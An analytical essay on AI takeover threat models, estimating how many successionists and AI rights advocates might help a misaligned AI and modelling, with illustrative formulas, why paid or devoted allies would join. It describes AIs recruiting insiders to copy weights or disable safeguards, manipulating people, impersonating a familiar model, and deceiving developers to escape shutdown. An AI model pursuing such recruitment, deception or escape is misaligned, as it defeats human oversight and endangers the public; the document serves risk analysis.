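# People who would side with an AI out of conviction: how many there are and how far an AI could rely on them

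## Why an AI's promises are hard to trust, and what a devoted ally changes

Some AI researchers worry that a future AI system might try to gain power that nobody meant to give it. It might escape its developers' control, copy itself to computers they do not run, or take over decisions that people now make. Researchers call such a system misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what its developers and the public want. Much of the writing on this danger concerns the system's possible goals and capabilities, and less of it concerns the people who might help the system. An AI has no body, no passport and no legal right to own a building, so human helpers would be useful to it. Many people in history have worked for a power hostile to their own side, some for pay and some because they believed in it.

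A paid ally helps an AI in return for money, position or protection, now or later. A devoted ally helps an AI gain or keep power, freedom or existence because they believe in it or its cause, and does not count on a reward. Devoted allies might come from among successionists (people who think it good or acceptable that AI should replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence), AI rights advocates (people who campaign to protect AI systems for their own sake), or users with a strong bond to one particular model. Most people in these groups have never helped an AI in this way. A person who shares a devoted ally's beliefs but has made no sacrifice for them is a sympathiser, and the difference between sympathisers and allies matters a good deal in judging the risk.

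### What an AI would need people for

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems with roughly human abilities in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, a workforce equal to perhaps 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. An AI in that position would have plenty of programmers and analysts, but it would lack whatever extra copies of itself could not supply.

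The clearest thing a devoted ally adds is legal standing. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs need a "headquarters", property where they can run servers and build equipment without anyone switching them off. A human ally can rent the servers and buy the land, and the authorities would find the site very hard to detect because it would officially belong to a person. The AIs would mostly supply the money, by giving the ally valuable inventions or instructions for getting rich, and the ally would spend the proceeds as they ask. Some allies could also provide access. An insider, someone whose job gives them access to an AI system, its safeguards or its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), could do things in an afternoon that no number of outsiders could do.

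An AI also depends on physical work, because it runs on chips, and making them takes a long chain of mines, factories, power stations and repair crews. The research group AI Impacts points out that an AI that killed everyone before it could run that whole chain itself would risk destroying itself too.

Even so, an AI may not need human help at every step. Karnofsky notes that nobody has to turn up in person to rent cloud servers, so an AI might pose as a customer, sign agreements digitally and pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency. He also suggests that small numbers could be enough. Even if humanity kept advanced AI scarce, a single system could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit "a few human allies" and grow from there, while looking from outside like a group of people running a trading firm. An AI would therefore need people most early on, while it is weak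 and its developers could still shut it down, and less as machines take over more of the physical economy.

### The paid ally's choice

Suppose an AI promises to make a technician rich once it is in charge, in return for help now. Economists and political scientists would call this a commitment problem, because it is hard to make a deal when one side cannot be held to its promise later. No court would enforce this promise, since courts do not enforce bargains to commit crimes, and an AI that had won might control the courts anyway. A general who seizes a country usually pays at least some of the officers who put him there because he still depends on them, but an AI that could run its own factories would depend on nobody. The technician would have no way to punish it for breaking its promise.

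Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, finds the same obstacle between whole societies in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He uses the bargaining model of war, in which two sides that would both lose by fighting may still fight because they misjudge each other's strength or cannot rely on each other's word. He argues that both failures are especially likely between humans and AIs of broadly human ability. A side that expects to be much stronger next year cannot easily make a binding promise this year. People also have trouble measuring what an AI can do and cannot read its inner workings. A recruit would have the same difficulty, and would have to guess at both the AI's honesty and its chances of winning.

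A simple formula puts the pieces together. It is an illustration, a way of keeping track of what matters, and nobody has fitted it to data. A paid ally who acts on expected gain will join if

p · k · R > c

where p is the chance that the AI succeeds, k the chance that it keeps its word, R the reward and c the cost of helping, including the punishment the person can expect. Take p = 0.1, R = $1 million and c = $20,000. (A cost of $20,000 could stand for a one-in-ten chance of losing something the person values at $200,000.) Then p · R is $100,000, and the offer is worth accepting only if k is greater than 20,000 ÷ 100,000, which is 0.2. The recruit must believe there is better than a one-in-five chance that an AI with nothing left to fear will pay a debt it no longer needs to pay.

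Small changes can rule out the deal. If the chance of success is 0.02 and the rest stays the same, k would have to exceed 1, which is impossible because k is a probability. The same happens if the expected cost rises to $100,000, which is not a high figure for a crime with a real prospect of prison.

If the AI promised more, so that R was $10 million, k would need to exceed only 0.02. But an AI can promise $10 million as easily as $1 million, and a sensible recruit would lower k as the offers grew. Adding a threat to the promise works better. Strictly, R is the difference between how a winning AI would treat its helpers and how it would treat everyone else. Someone who thinks everyone else will die may put R very high, and then even a slim hope that the AI would keep its word could move them. Karnofsky's list of recruiting methods includes threats and blackmail as well as promises such as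 "we'll treat you better when we do". An AI that would kill everyone who had not helped it can't be relied on to spare those who had, though frightened people may not reason that way.

Payment on the spot removes k. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, includes a fictional account of an escaped AI named Sable. According to The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* (2025), Sable funds organised crime to do its bidding and pays for a hidden laboratory with money from someone it has manipulated through gambling wins. Nobody has to trust the AI beyond the next transfer. So the commitment problem does not stop an AI from hiring people for small jobs, but it matters when a job carries a heavy personal risk and the only reward large enough to cover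 that risk would come after the AI's victory.

Matthew Barnett, of the startup Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI models, has debated online how high k could reasonably be. One opponent proposed a thought experiment about someone ruled by hostile aliens who were building AI. That person would do well to side with the AI, the opponent argued, because it would offer a decent chance of something in return, whereas the aliens would probably fail to reward a collaborator even if individual aliens meant to. Barnett answered that if AIs can make reliable promises there, they can also make them on Earth under ordinary law. They could sell their labour, gather wealth and hold influential jobs, while people retired in great comfort and slowly lost influence. Another critic replied that, early on, nobody could tell an AI that would keep its promises from one that honoured small promises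 only while human institutions could punish it.

The critic's reply is the one that matters to the technician, because a record of promises kept under threat is weak evidence about k, which describes how the AI behaves once the threat is gone. In Barnett's favor, an AI that ended up with most of the world's wealth could pay a few helpers at almost no cost to itself, and a system that training had made thoroughly honest might pay simply because it had promised to. But a misaligned AI would be rather unusual if a recruit could be confident that it was that honest.

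Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, wants to make some of these promises believable. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he called for paying AI systems for their work, training them to avoid risk, and creating institutions that let humans make credible contracts with them. Such institutions would raise k for open and lawful trade, but they would do little for the technician, whose side of the bargain is a crime.

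### The devoted ally's choice

A devoted ally does not need the AI to pay anyone. The corresponding formula, again an illustration with no data behind it, is that the person joins if

d · s · V + w > c

Here d is how much this one person's help changes the chance that the AI succeeds, s is the chance that the AI's success brings about what the person values, V is how much they value it, and w is the satisfaction they get from acting. To compare V and w with the cost, we have to express them in money, as the amount the person would give up for them. This is a crude measure, but it is usable.

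For a devoted ally, the term s replaces the promise-keeping term k, which was the weakest point in the AI's offer, but s also depends on trust. A paid ally has to believe that the AI will do one particular thing after it wins, while a devoted ally has to believe that the AI is the kind of thing whose victory would be good. No contract or instalment plan can support that broader belief. A friendly manner in conversation doesn't settle it either, since an AI can profess a person's ideals as easily as it can promise them a million dollars.

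Yudkowsky and Soares think that s is very low for nearly everything a sympathiser might hope for. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that they care about the welfare of minds that run on transistors and want humanity to build superhuman minds one day, but don't expect a superintelligence built in a hurry to share such concerns. They argue that it might not be conscious, and that even if it were, it would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds. Since most possible minds do not value variety for its own sake, one that gained absolute power would probably use it to shut out every other kind of civilisation, including those an admirer of AI would most like to see. Anyone who accepts this argument should put s near zero and not side with the AI, however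 large V is.

The argument barely applies to some people. A person who thinks a more capable intelligence should replace humanity, whatever it does afterward, gets what they want almost by definition if the AI succeeds, so for them s is close to 1. The same is true of a user who only wants a certain model to keep running. Yudkowsky and Soares's reasons apply most strongly to idealists whose cause depends on what the AI does with its power.

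For most people, d is too small to justify a large cost. Suppose someone values the AI's success at $10 million, which is a great deal for an ordinary person, and puts s at 0.5. If their help raises the AI's chances by one in a million, d · s · V comes to $5. To justify a cost of $20,000 on those grounds alone, d would have to exceed 0.004, or one in 250, and hardly any member of the public could change the odds that much. Whether they help therefore depends almost entirely on w. Voting is similar. One ballot almost never decides a national election, yet millions of people vote, largely because they value having voted, and turnout would drop sharply if voting cost each of them a month's pay.

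So conviction should tend to produce expressive acts, such as posting, signing and wearing the badge, well before it produces acts that require real sacrifice. Expressive acts deliver w at once, whether or not the AI ever succeeds, and they take almost no effort or risk. A large and noisy movement could therefore include very few people who would risk a job.

Some cases escape this reasoning. An insider may have a d of 0.01 or more, and at that level the same $10 million and the same s give $50,000, well over the cost. Someone who counts the welfare of all future minds may set V so high that even a one-in-a-million d is enough. At $100 billion, the result is again $50,000. Few people act on such arithmetic, but some might. Groups can also raise w, because a movement can offer membership, status and the good opinion of friends straight away, whether or not the AI wins or keeps its word. The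 Spectator reports that in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, Sable starts "AI cults" whose members happily serve it, and that Soares expects some people to hand AI the means of destruction "gleefully". But w can also be negative. Many sympathisers who would find it satisfying to speak up for an AI would feel sick at the thought of committing sabotage that betrayed colleagues or put their families in danger.

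The Spectator's article also describes an experiment that Yudkowsky ran in 2002, in which a person played an AI locked in a box and tried to persuade a gatekeeper, over online chat, to release it. The gatekeeper had been warned that the "AI" was dangerous, and the player had two hours and nothing of value to offer. At least two gatekeepers let the "AI" out. This shows that talk alone can move some people who expect no payment, but it is weak evidence about devotion. The gatekeepers knew that they were in an exercise and that no real AI would escape, so c was close to zero, and people who are willing to lose a game may not be willing to go to prison.

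Barnett's own case for siding with AI fits neither formula neatly. He has said that he feels much more loyalty to the people now alive than to the human species and its future descendants. Earlier AI could save lives by speeding up medicine, which he counts among the best reasons to hurry, though he grants that the dangers weigh against it. If he is to extend his concern to beings who do not exist yet, he sees stronger practical reasons to include future AIs than future humans, because the AIs will probably be far more powerful. He also says that he does not derive morality from such calculations. His case is partly an argument from reward, but everybody would receive the reward whether or not they helped, so it gives no individual a selfish reason to take a risk for an AI.

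Barnett describes a future in which AIs overtake people lawfully, through work and trade, so it would be unfair to read him as recruiting for a coup. He and two Mechanize colleagues have rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's book as vague theory and parable (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). But he thinks that if humans and AIs ever went to war, the sides would probably not divide cleanly along those lines, which implies that he expects some people to side with the AIs. In a shorter version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein explains that he took up the question of such a war partly because of an online exchange between Barnett and Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk.

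### A ladder of support

If people first show conviction through acts that require little sacrifice, a count of believers will mislead unless it records what each one has done. Five levels, ordered by how much the person sacrifices by acting, are enough for most purposes.

| Rung | What the person does | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | Holds the belief, or tells a pollster so | Nothing |
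| Speaking | Posts, signs a petition, argues the case in public | Minutes, perhaps some ridicule |
| Giving time or money | Organises a campaign, donates, pays to host a model | Evenings and savings |
| Accepting personal loss | Resigns a post, breaks with friends or family | Career, relationships |
| Breaking rules | Copies weights, disables a safeguard, lies to an employer | Dismissal, possibly prison |

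Sympathisers are on the two lowest rungs of the ladder. Most kinds of evidence cover only part of it. An opinion poll measures agreement, a petition counts people who speak up, and court cases or company investigations identify rule-breakers, usually late and surely not all of them.

The ladder ranks support by how much it demands of a person, not by how dangerous it is. Nearly everything on its first four rungs is lawful, and much of it is ordinary politics. A donor who funds a campaign for AI welfare has given more than most people ever will and threatens nobody. But an insider may go straight from private agreement to breaking rules, because the act (copying a file, approving a request) takes minutes and requires no experience of activism.

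People's places on the ladder can also change. Karnofsky remarks in his Cold Takes post that in civil wars and revolutions people go from "not fighting" to "fighting" quickly once they see a chance of succeeding together. He was thinking of AIs that might bide their time, but the point also applies to their human supporters. In the formulas, a visible chance of victory raises p for the paid ally. For the devoted ally it may raise d, if the contest looks close enough for one person to matter. A count of supporters taken in quiet times could therefore underestimate how many there would be in a crisis.

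### Loyal to what?

Two people on the same rung may want quite different things, and an AI could not use them in the same way.

Someone loyal to one model, or to the persona it presents, may work hard to stop its retirement and feel nothing for other systems. They might even resent the newer model that replaced it, and so be useless to that model. Loyalty to all AIs is broader and easier to exploit, since any system can claim to be a victim. But AIs may have conflicting goals, and a person who sides with AIs in general has no rule for choosing between them.

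Someone loyal to an idea, such as humanity being succeeded by something better, will back whichever AI seems most likely to bring that about, and may abandon or denounce one that seems disappointing. In this case the s term matters most, and argument can change it.

Product loyalty is the motive most easily mistaken for devotion. Some of the people who campaigned to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o available seem to have wanted a tool or companion back as it was before, which a company can provide by restoring the service. An AI seeking power has little to offer such people and little to gain from them, unless it pretends to be the tool or companion they miss. The pretence would work even better on someone who is devoted to a single model and knows it only by how it talks. Another system might copy that way of talking well enough that the person would help it without realizing it was a different system.

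## Counting the people who want AI to succeed humanity

Successionists are loyal to an idea about what should come after humanity, and some of them work for the companies that build AI. A few dozen people in the right jobs could therefore matter more than a much larger number of enthusiastic users. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who named the view, strictly defines a successionist as someone who expects machines to cause human extinction within our lifetimes and accepts it. Most people use the word more broadly and leave open whether any humans would survive. Estimates of how common the view is differ partly because people define it differently.

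### The case for a successor

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, presented the machines that would succeed humanity as its children in the title of his 1988 book, *Mind Children*. Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, quotes him as less alarmed than many because he regards future machines as our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form". On this view, nothing terrible happens when machines inherit the world, since every generation makes way for its children. Hugo de Garis, who spent years trying to build artificial brains, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that the prospect of godlike machines would split humanity into "Cosmists", who want to build them, and "Terrans", who would rather fight than allow it, and that the war between them could kill billions. His Cosmists would be acting out of conviction, since they would risk death for machines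 that do not exist yet and so cannot have promised them anything.

In 2015 Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism", an unjust preference for one's own species, because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. Successionists still make this charge against their critics. Sigal Samuel recounts the quarrel in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, cites the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The public knows Page's view mostly through people who heard him, including Musk, who was arguing against him.

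The charge of speciesism draws on earlier moral progress. If skin colour is a bad reason to discount someone's suffering, and species is a bad reason to discount an animal's, then being made of silicon looks like a bad reason to discount a machine's. If so, a conscious AI's interests deserve equal consideration, which is as far as many AI rights advocates want to go. Concluding that AI should replace humanity also requires assuming that the machines would have far more at stake than we do.

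Total utilitarians, who think the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, could supply that premise. An AI might feel more pleasure than a person on the same amount of energy, and there could be vastly more AIs than people, so a universe of happy machines could hold more wellbeing than any human one. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay that opposes this reasoning, attributes it to a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who call such machines "super-beneficiaries". But Shulman and Bostrom describe a compromise well short of extinction, in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans keep 0.01%. That share of the reachable universe would still be enormously more than humanity has now.

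Richard Sutton puts less weight on pleasure. He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA," he told the writer David A. Price, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. He argues that most species die out and that humans may not always be the most interesting part of the universe. He wants understanding and intelligence to continue, and said in an interview for Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* that they "can go on without meat humans". He thinks that insisting on control over AI is like wanting a button to switch off a misbehaving child, and that "we should not resist succession".

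The comparison with raising a child leaves out people outside the family. Parents who raise a child without an off button don't give the child power over everyone else's life, and the police intervene when grown children start killing people. Sutton's best-known remark about extinction is also conditional. He said he thought it would be OK "if it was really true" that humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

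Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts online as Based Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. He borrows a theory from thermodynamics that matter in a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture more of that energy and turn more of it into entropy. On this theory, life and intelligence are both results of that process. Verdon concludes that the universe tends toward futures in which matter gets steadily better at this, and that people should help it along. He has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Even if the physics is right, the fact that matter tends to behave this way doesn't mean people should help.

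Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, asks instead what deserves to last. He has compared consciousness to a flame, perhaps the most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He thinks we should let AI take over the flame if it could carry it much further and have experiences we cannot imagine, and he calls such an AI a "worthy successor". In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), David Shapiro, who used to hold this view, takes Faggella's term "potentia" to mean something like the spark of life. He reads Faggella as saying that people are morally obliged to create a better species than their own and then make way for it.

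Samuel answers that nothing has value from a cosmic standpoint. Value is always value to someone, and we are valuable to ourselves. Faggella could reply that future AIs would be someone too, and the question then becomes who gets to decide. Kulveit has a stronger case on that question. He objects that successionists defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then act as if they had shown that the one now in prospect is good. He also points out that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way mainly by force or deception. This matters for recruitment because a group with no hope of winning a vote has more reason than most to seek a powerful ally.

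### Replacement, merger and handover

Faggella organised an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, and Samuel attended on condition that she named only the keynote speakers. Not everyone there called themselves a successionist. Some were transhumanists, who want to use technology to give people longer lives, better minds and eventually minds that run on computers. Others hoped for descendants who would leave humanity behind. A biologist told her that AI should work out how best to merge with people and that only a select group would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company said he was fine with no humans surviving, because the human spirit would live on in AIs that had learned from human writing.

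Émile Torres (2026), a long-standing critic of Silicon Valley's ideas about the future, argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label hides people like the biologist. According to Torres, many technologists want posthumans to take over from our species but reject AI successionism because they want those posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. Torres therefore considers the label too narrow, since ordinary people might lose out either way. But the distinction is still useful for judging who would help an AI. Someone who wants to become a posthuman needs AI to stay useful to them, and an AI that took power for itself might prevent their plans along with everyone else's.

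Other people want AI to run things but not to replace anybody. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that it is very important to give most high-stakes decisions to AIs. Its author, the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, wants the AIs to be "aligned, coherent, and well-tested" first, and to keep revising their values by reflection, because he thinks such AIs are more likely than people to get important moral questions right. Supporters of this kind of handover, in which people deliberately give AI systems the final say, mostly expect humans to live well under it.

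| View | What its holders want | What becomes of people |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | AI developed quickly, for its benefits | They stay in charge and grow richer |
| Merger | Human beings remade with technology | Some continue in an altered form |
| Handover | AI has the final say once it is demonstrably better | They live on under decisions made by AI |
| Succession | AI becomes the leading form of intelligence | They may fade away or die out |

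One person can hold two of these views at once, and a post on social media rarely contains enough to place its writer.

### How many there are

No published survey seems to have asked AI researchers directly whether they want AI to succeed humanity. In the largest survey of the field, Korzekwa and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI conferences and journals for their predictions. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. A researcher who dreads that outcome could give the same date as one who looks forward to it.

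The closest thing to a count comes from Critch. In 2024, drawing on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he estimated that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, are okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. AI Frontiers gives estimates from Critch that separate people by their reasons. He estimates that about 5% of AI professionals think AI will be fitter for survival, so we should embrace that and go extinct as almost all species do. About 10% are comfortable with extinction because they think AI will be morally superior and the universe will be better for it. Together the two groups make up about 10% to 15% of AI professionals, depending on how much they overlap.

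These figures are one person's impressions and could be too high or too low. Critch has worked on AI risk for over a decade and written publicly about the subject, so people with strong opinions on extinction may seek him out, and a colleague who cheerfully accepts the end of humanity is hard to forget. People also sometimes say things in casual conversation that they don't really believe, while others may keep quiet even with him. At an AI company with 3,000 staff, 1% would be 30 people and 15% would be 450, a difference large enough to change what a security team should do. All of them would be on the lowest rungs of the ladder of support, because Critch recorded only what colleagues told him, not what they had done.

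The New York symposium is better evidence of the positions successionists hold than of their number. Attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape US government policy on AI. Not everyone there agreed with successionism, since one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, wanted AI to remain a tool. Samuel writes that successionism "is not a fringe view", but Faggella told Carson that the symposium was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". The only headcount Samuel gives is of the couple of dozen people who went on to a hotel balcony for drinks.

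Jaron Lanier, a founder of virtual reality who often criticises the industry, says that believers are few but "positioned in stations of great influence", as Landymore reports. Shapiro describes a "growing, but still small" chorus. Neither man gives a count, and Lanier's description includes researchers who complain that people are too attached to their own species, which is a weaker position than wanting the species gone.

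People who want AI to succeed humanity have a reason to hide it. According to AI Frontiers, Michael Druggan, then an employee of Musk's xAI, posted accelerationist opinions on X and soon afterwards announced that he no longer worked there because of "things I posted on this account relating to my stance on AI philosophy". This is his own explanation, and he may not have expected the posts to end his job, but others in the industry who share his opinions have probably noticed. Public statements therefore probably understate the number of successionists in the industry, and employers may have more reason to worry about those who learned from Druggan to stay quiet than about those who speak up.

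The common error of counting everyone who likes fast AI progress as a successionist overstates the number by much more. Samuel comes close to this error when she writes that tech heavyweights have "come on board". Her examples are the investor Marc Andreessen, who listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints"; Garry Tan of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, who put "e/acc" in his social media biography and invested in Verdon's chip company; and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who told Verdon on X that "you cannot outaccelerate me". None of this shows that any of them wants humanity to step aside. Andreessen writes in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Kulveit quotes as raw material for successionism, that we "will always be the masters of technology", a claim a successionist could hardly accept. Many people seem to have taken up the e/acc label because they dislike regulation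 and want new things built, without ever reading Verdon on entropy.

Musk is harder to place. He resisted Page in 2015, and he has said that he started his brain-chip company, Neuralink, to help humans merge with AI. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took Musk to be saying that AI should replace our species. He may have meant that, or he may have been joking about a bleak prediction. If Musk's views are this uncertain even though he is so widely quoted, it would be unwise to classify thousands of engineers by their posts.

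### The November 2026 dispute over handover

The milder view became a public dispute on 25 November 2026, when Axios published *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026). Madison Mills reported that a consensus had developed among some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. She cited people familiar with internal discussions and did not say how many employees held this view.

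Mills linked the view to past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview with *The New York Times*, he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had argued for human control in many public remarks and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

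Amodei answered within hours. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will to AI, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He said he opposes letting AI govern a society but has mixed views on letting it finish a particular job, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said that society may need to limit how independently AI builds the next generation of AI. Axios stood by its report, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

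Axios had presented two rival executives as critics of Anthropic's outlook, though both had spoken before the article appeared and neither had named the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future", and at a conference that month he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Constantin (2026) records in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Amodei also called giving governance to AI a "terrible idea". But Amodei accused unnamed AI executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, agreed with his criticism of the slogans.

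Amodei's denial is weak evidence of what Anthropic's staff believe, because he was speaking for himself. He also had reason to be careful, since Anthropic had listed its shares only the week before and public feeling against AI was running high. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, gives a less conspiratorial reading. He says most AI companies and their leaders know that handover is deeply unwanted and a poor solution, but they have no better one, so they talk about doing something democratic and hope to work out the rest later.

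Mowshowitz's reading fits what an employee of one of the big labs told Ruxandra Teslo, as she reports in *Handing over humanity* (2026). He said rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but he could see no other option once superintelligence arrived, and it was much better than everyone dying. Dean Ball of OpenAI calls the attitude a "silent consensus" and considers it extraordinarily common in AI safety circles. He told Mills that people who hold it "don't always think it's good", though some do. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover, with a higher share inside the companies. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks at the time, so her estimate is about as reliable as Critch's, and perhaps less.

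Even if the figure is right, and a third of the people who work on AI safety would accept a future in which AI has the final say, hardly any of them would be recruits for a misaligned AI. The employee Teslo met is resigned to handover, and people who are resigned to something do not take risks to bring it about. Adelstein wants handover, but only to AIs that have passed the tests, and an AI that schemed its way past its developers would have failed them. The danger from supporters of handover is that they might misjudge the tests and openly give authority to a misaligned AI, which would then not need a secret ally to obtain it.

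### Why the view spreads

Kulveit's explanation centers on the discomfort of people who build AI. Most of them know the basic argument that humans may not stay in control of minds much more powerful than their own, yet they work on building such minds and want to think of themselves as good people. He also lists other tensions, including sadness at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread of catastrophe, and a wish to be on the winning side of history. Many also have a lifelong habit of associating technology with progress.

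People who feel such a conflict are receptive to any story that removes it. Drawing on evolutionary theory, Kulveit argues that people constantly recombine old ideas and repeat the few combinations that relieve a widespread discomfort. Successionism lets AI developers believe that their work is heroic, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. It combines ideas that already existed. Contempt for human cruelty and stupidity makes our replacement seem less sad, the long fight against prejudice makes resistance to AI look like bigotry, and talk of evolution makes the outcome seem inevitable. He notes that successionism is a less common answer to the conflict than others, such as "it's better if the good guys" build AI.

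He expects the pressure to be strongest among people closest to AI development and to grow as very powerful AI approaches. He also thinks AI systems themselves may spread such ideas, usually in softer versions about partnership between humans and machines. If he is right, a count taken in 2024 is already out of date, and these views should be more common inside AI companies than outside them.

A commenter under Kulveit's post, who mostly agreed about the power of such forces, objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same post about AI safety. The objection is sound but limited. A belief can be both comforting and true, and people who warn of catastrophe also get comfort from their beliefs, such as the feeling of knowing a very important secret. Kulveit had said at the start of his post that he would not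 examine whether the claims were true, and he put brief counterarguments in an appendix. In later discussion he admitted to somewhat overlapping concerns about the beliefs of people who expect doom, but held that few successionists had reached their view by careful reasoning, since hardly any philosophers endorse the forms he describes. Another reader doubted the mechanism, suggesting that many successionists never felt any fear or sadness for the belief to relieve, because they had always assumed that progress was good.

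Nobody has tested Kulveit's account, for instance by asking developers how anxious they felt before they changed their minds. But if it is right about where most successionists come from, most of them should be poor recruits for an AI. People who adopt a belief because it lets them go on with well-paid work in peace can hold it without doing anything more. Sabotage, or smuggling out a model's weights, would bring back the discomfort the belief had removed and carry a good chance of prison.

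### Which AI a successionist would help

Critch's two groups would respond differently to an AI that asked for help. People who think the fitter species should win would accept almost any victorious AI, so for them s, the chance that the AI's success brings about what they value, is close to 1. But their view gives them little reason to help. An AI that needs an engineer to sneak it out of a building has not yet shown that it is fitter than the people guarding the door. Anyone who believes with Sutton that succession is inevitable should also conclude that d, the difference one person can make, is roughly zero. Verdon does urge people to speed things up, and an accelerationist could answer that bringing the future forward by a year is worth a great deal, but he could do that lawfully through ordinary work.

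The larger group expects AI to be morally superior, but its members would have to be convinced that a particular AI is. Some would require it to be conscious, others to be capable of great happiness or wiser than we are. Lying to its developers and stealing computing power would be poor evidence of superior morals. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a hastily built superintelligence would probably not care about flourishing minds applies fully to this group. Its members tend to read such arguments and may change their minds, as Shapiro did. Faggella might oppose an AI that turned out to want only more computer chips, since his whole project is to ask what would make a successor worthy.

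The weakness in this reassurance is that the AI would supply much of the evidence. Nobody knows how to check whether a machine is conscious, and a capable system could describe a rich inner life to anyone who hoped to hear about one. It could also claim that it deceived people only because it was a prisoner with no other choice. Someone already convinced that humans are the worse stewards may accept these claims more readily than a neutral observer would.

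An AI Frontiers essay describes when such a believer might act. In its scenario, the public votes to limit what AIs may do and to keep humans in control permanently. Utilitarians inside an AI company believe that their systems share their values and would govern better, so they see a permanent limit as the loss of almost everything that could ever have mattered. They might then be tempted to release an AI that could take control, even at some risk of human extinction. The essay is a polemic that names nobody who has proposed this, and it allows that perhaps none of the company leaders it discusses would endorse extinction. But the scenario combines an enormous imagined loss, a deadline and a job that provides access, which would raise both V and d for an insider. The labs also employ people who want AI slowed, and an insider would have to get such a plan past them.

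A second trigger is fear of a human tyrant. Tom Davidson, of Forethought, has written that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover", comparing an AI that controls the world with a single person who does. Someone who is not a successionist could still decide that the AI was the lesser evil if they feared that one executive or general was about to seize power through AI.

Critch thinks that perhaps 1 to 10% of humans will knowingly tolerate an economy in which the mines, factories, freight and power stations that machines need keep growing while farming and health care decline. He puts a 50% chance on human extinction by this slow route, on top of the 35% he gives to losing control of one of the first very capable systems. The AIs in this scenario recruit no one and may be perfectly obedient, carrying out the instructions of owners who care little what happens to everyone else. Training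 models never to seek power or solicit help would therefore make no difference.

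## Counting the people who campaign for AI rights

Successionists borrow the charge of speciesism from AI rights advocates, whose aim is more modest. These advocates think that some AI systems have, or may one day have, subjective experience, meaning that it feels like something to be them. Most want companies and governments to take some care in how they treat a being that might suffer.

### What advocates ask for

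The mildest demand is that people should not mistreat AI systems, and Anthropic has partly met it. In August 2025 the company gave Claude the ability to end a conversation, mainly for the model's own welfare (eWeek, *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious Is 'Dangerous'*). It has since banned abusive behaviour toward its models, according to *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness* by Naaman and Pasquale (2026), who think the ban is a mistake. A rude user may lose a chat under these rules, but Anthropic can still retrain Claude or switch it off.

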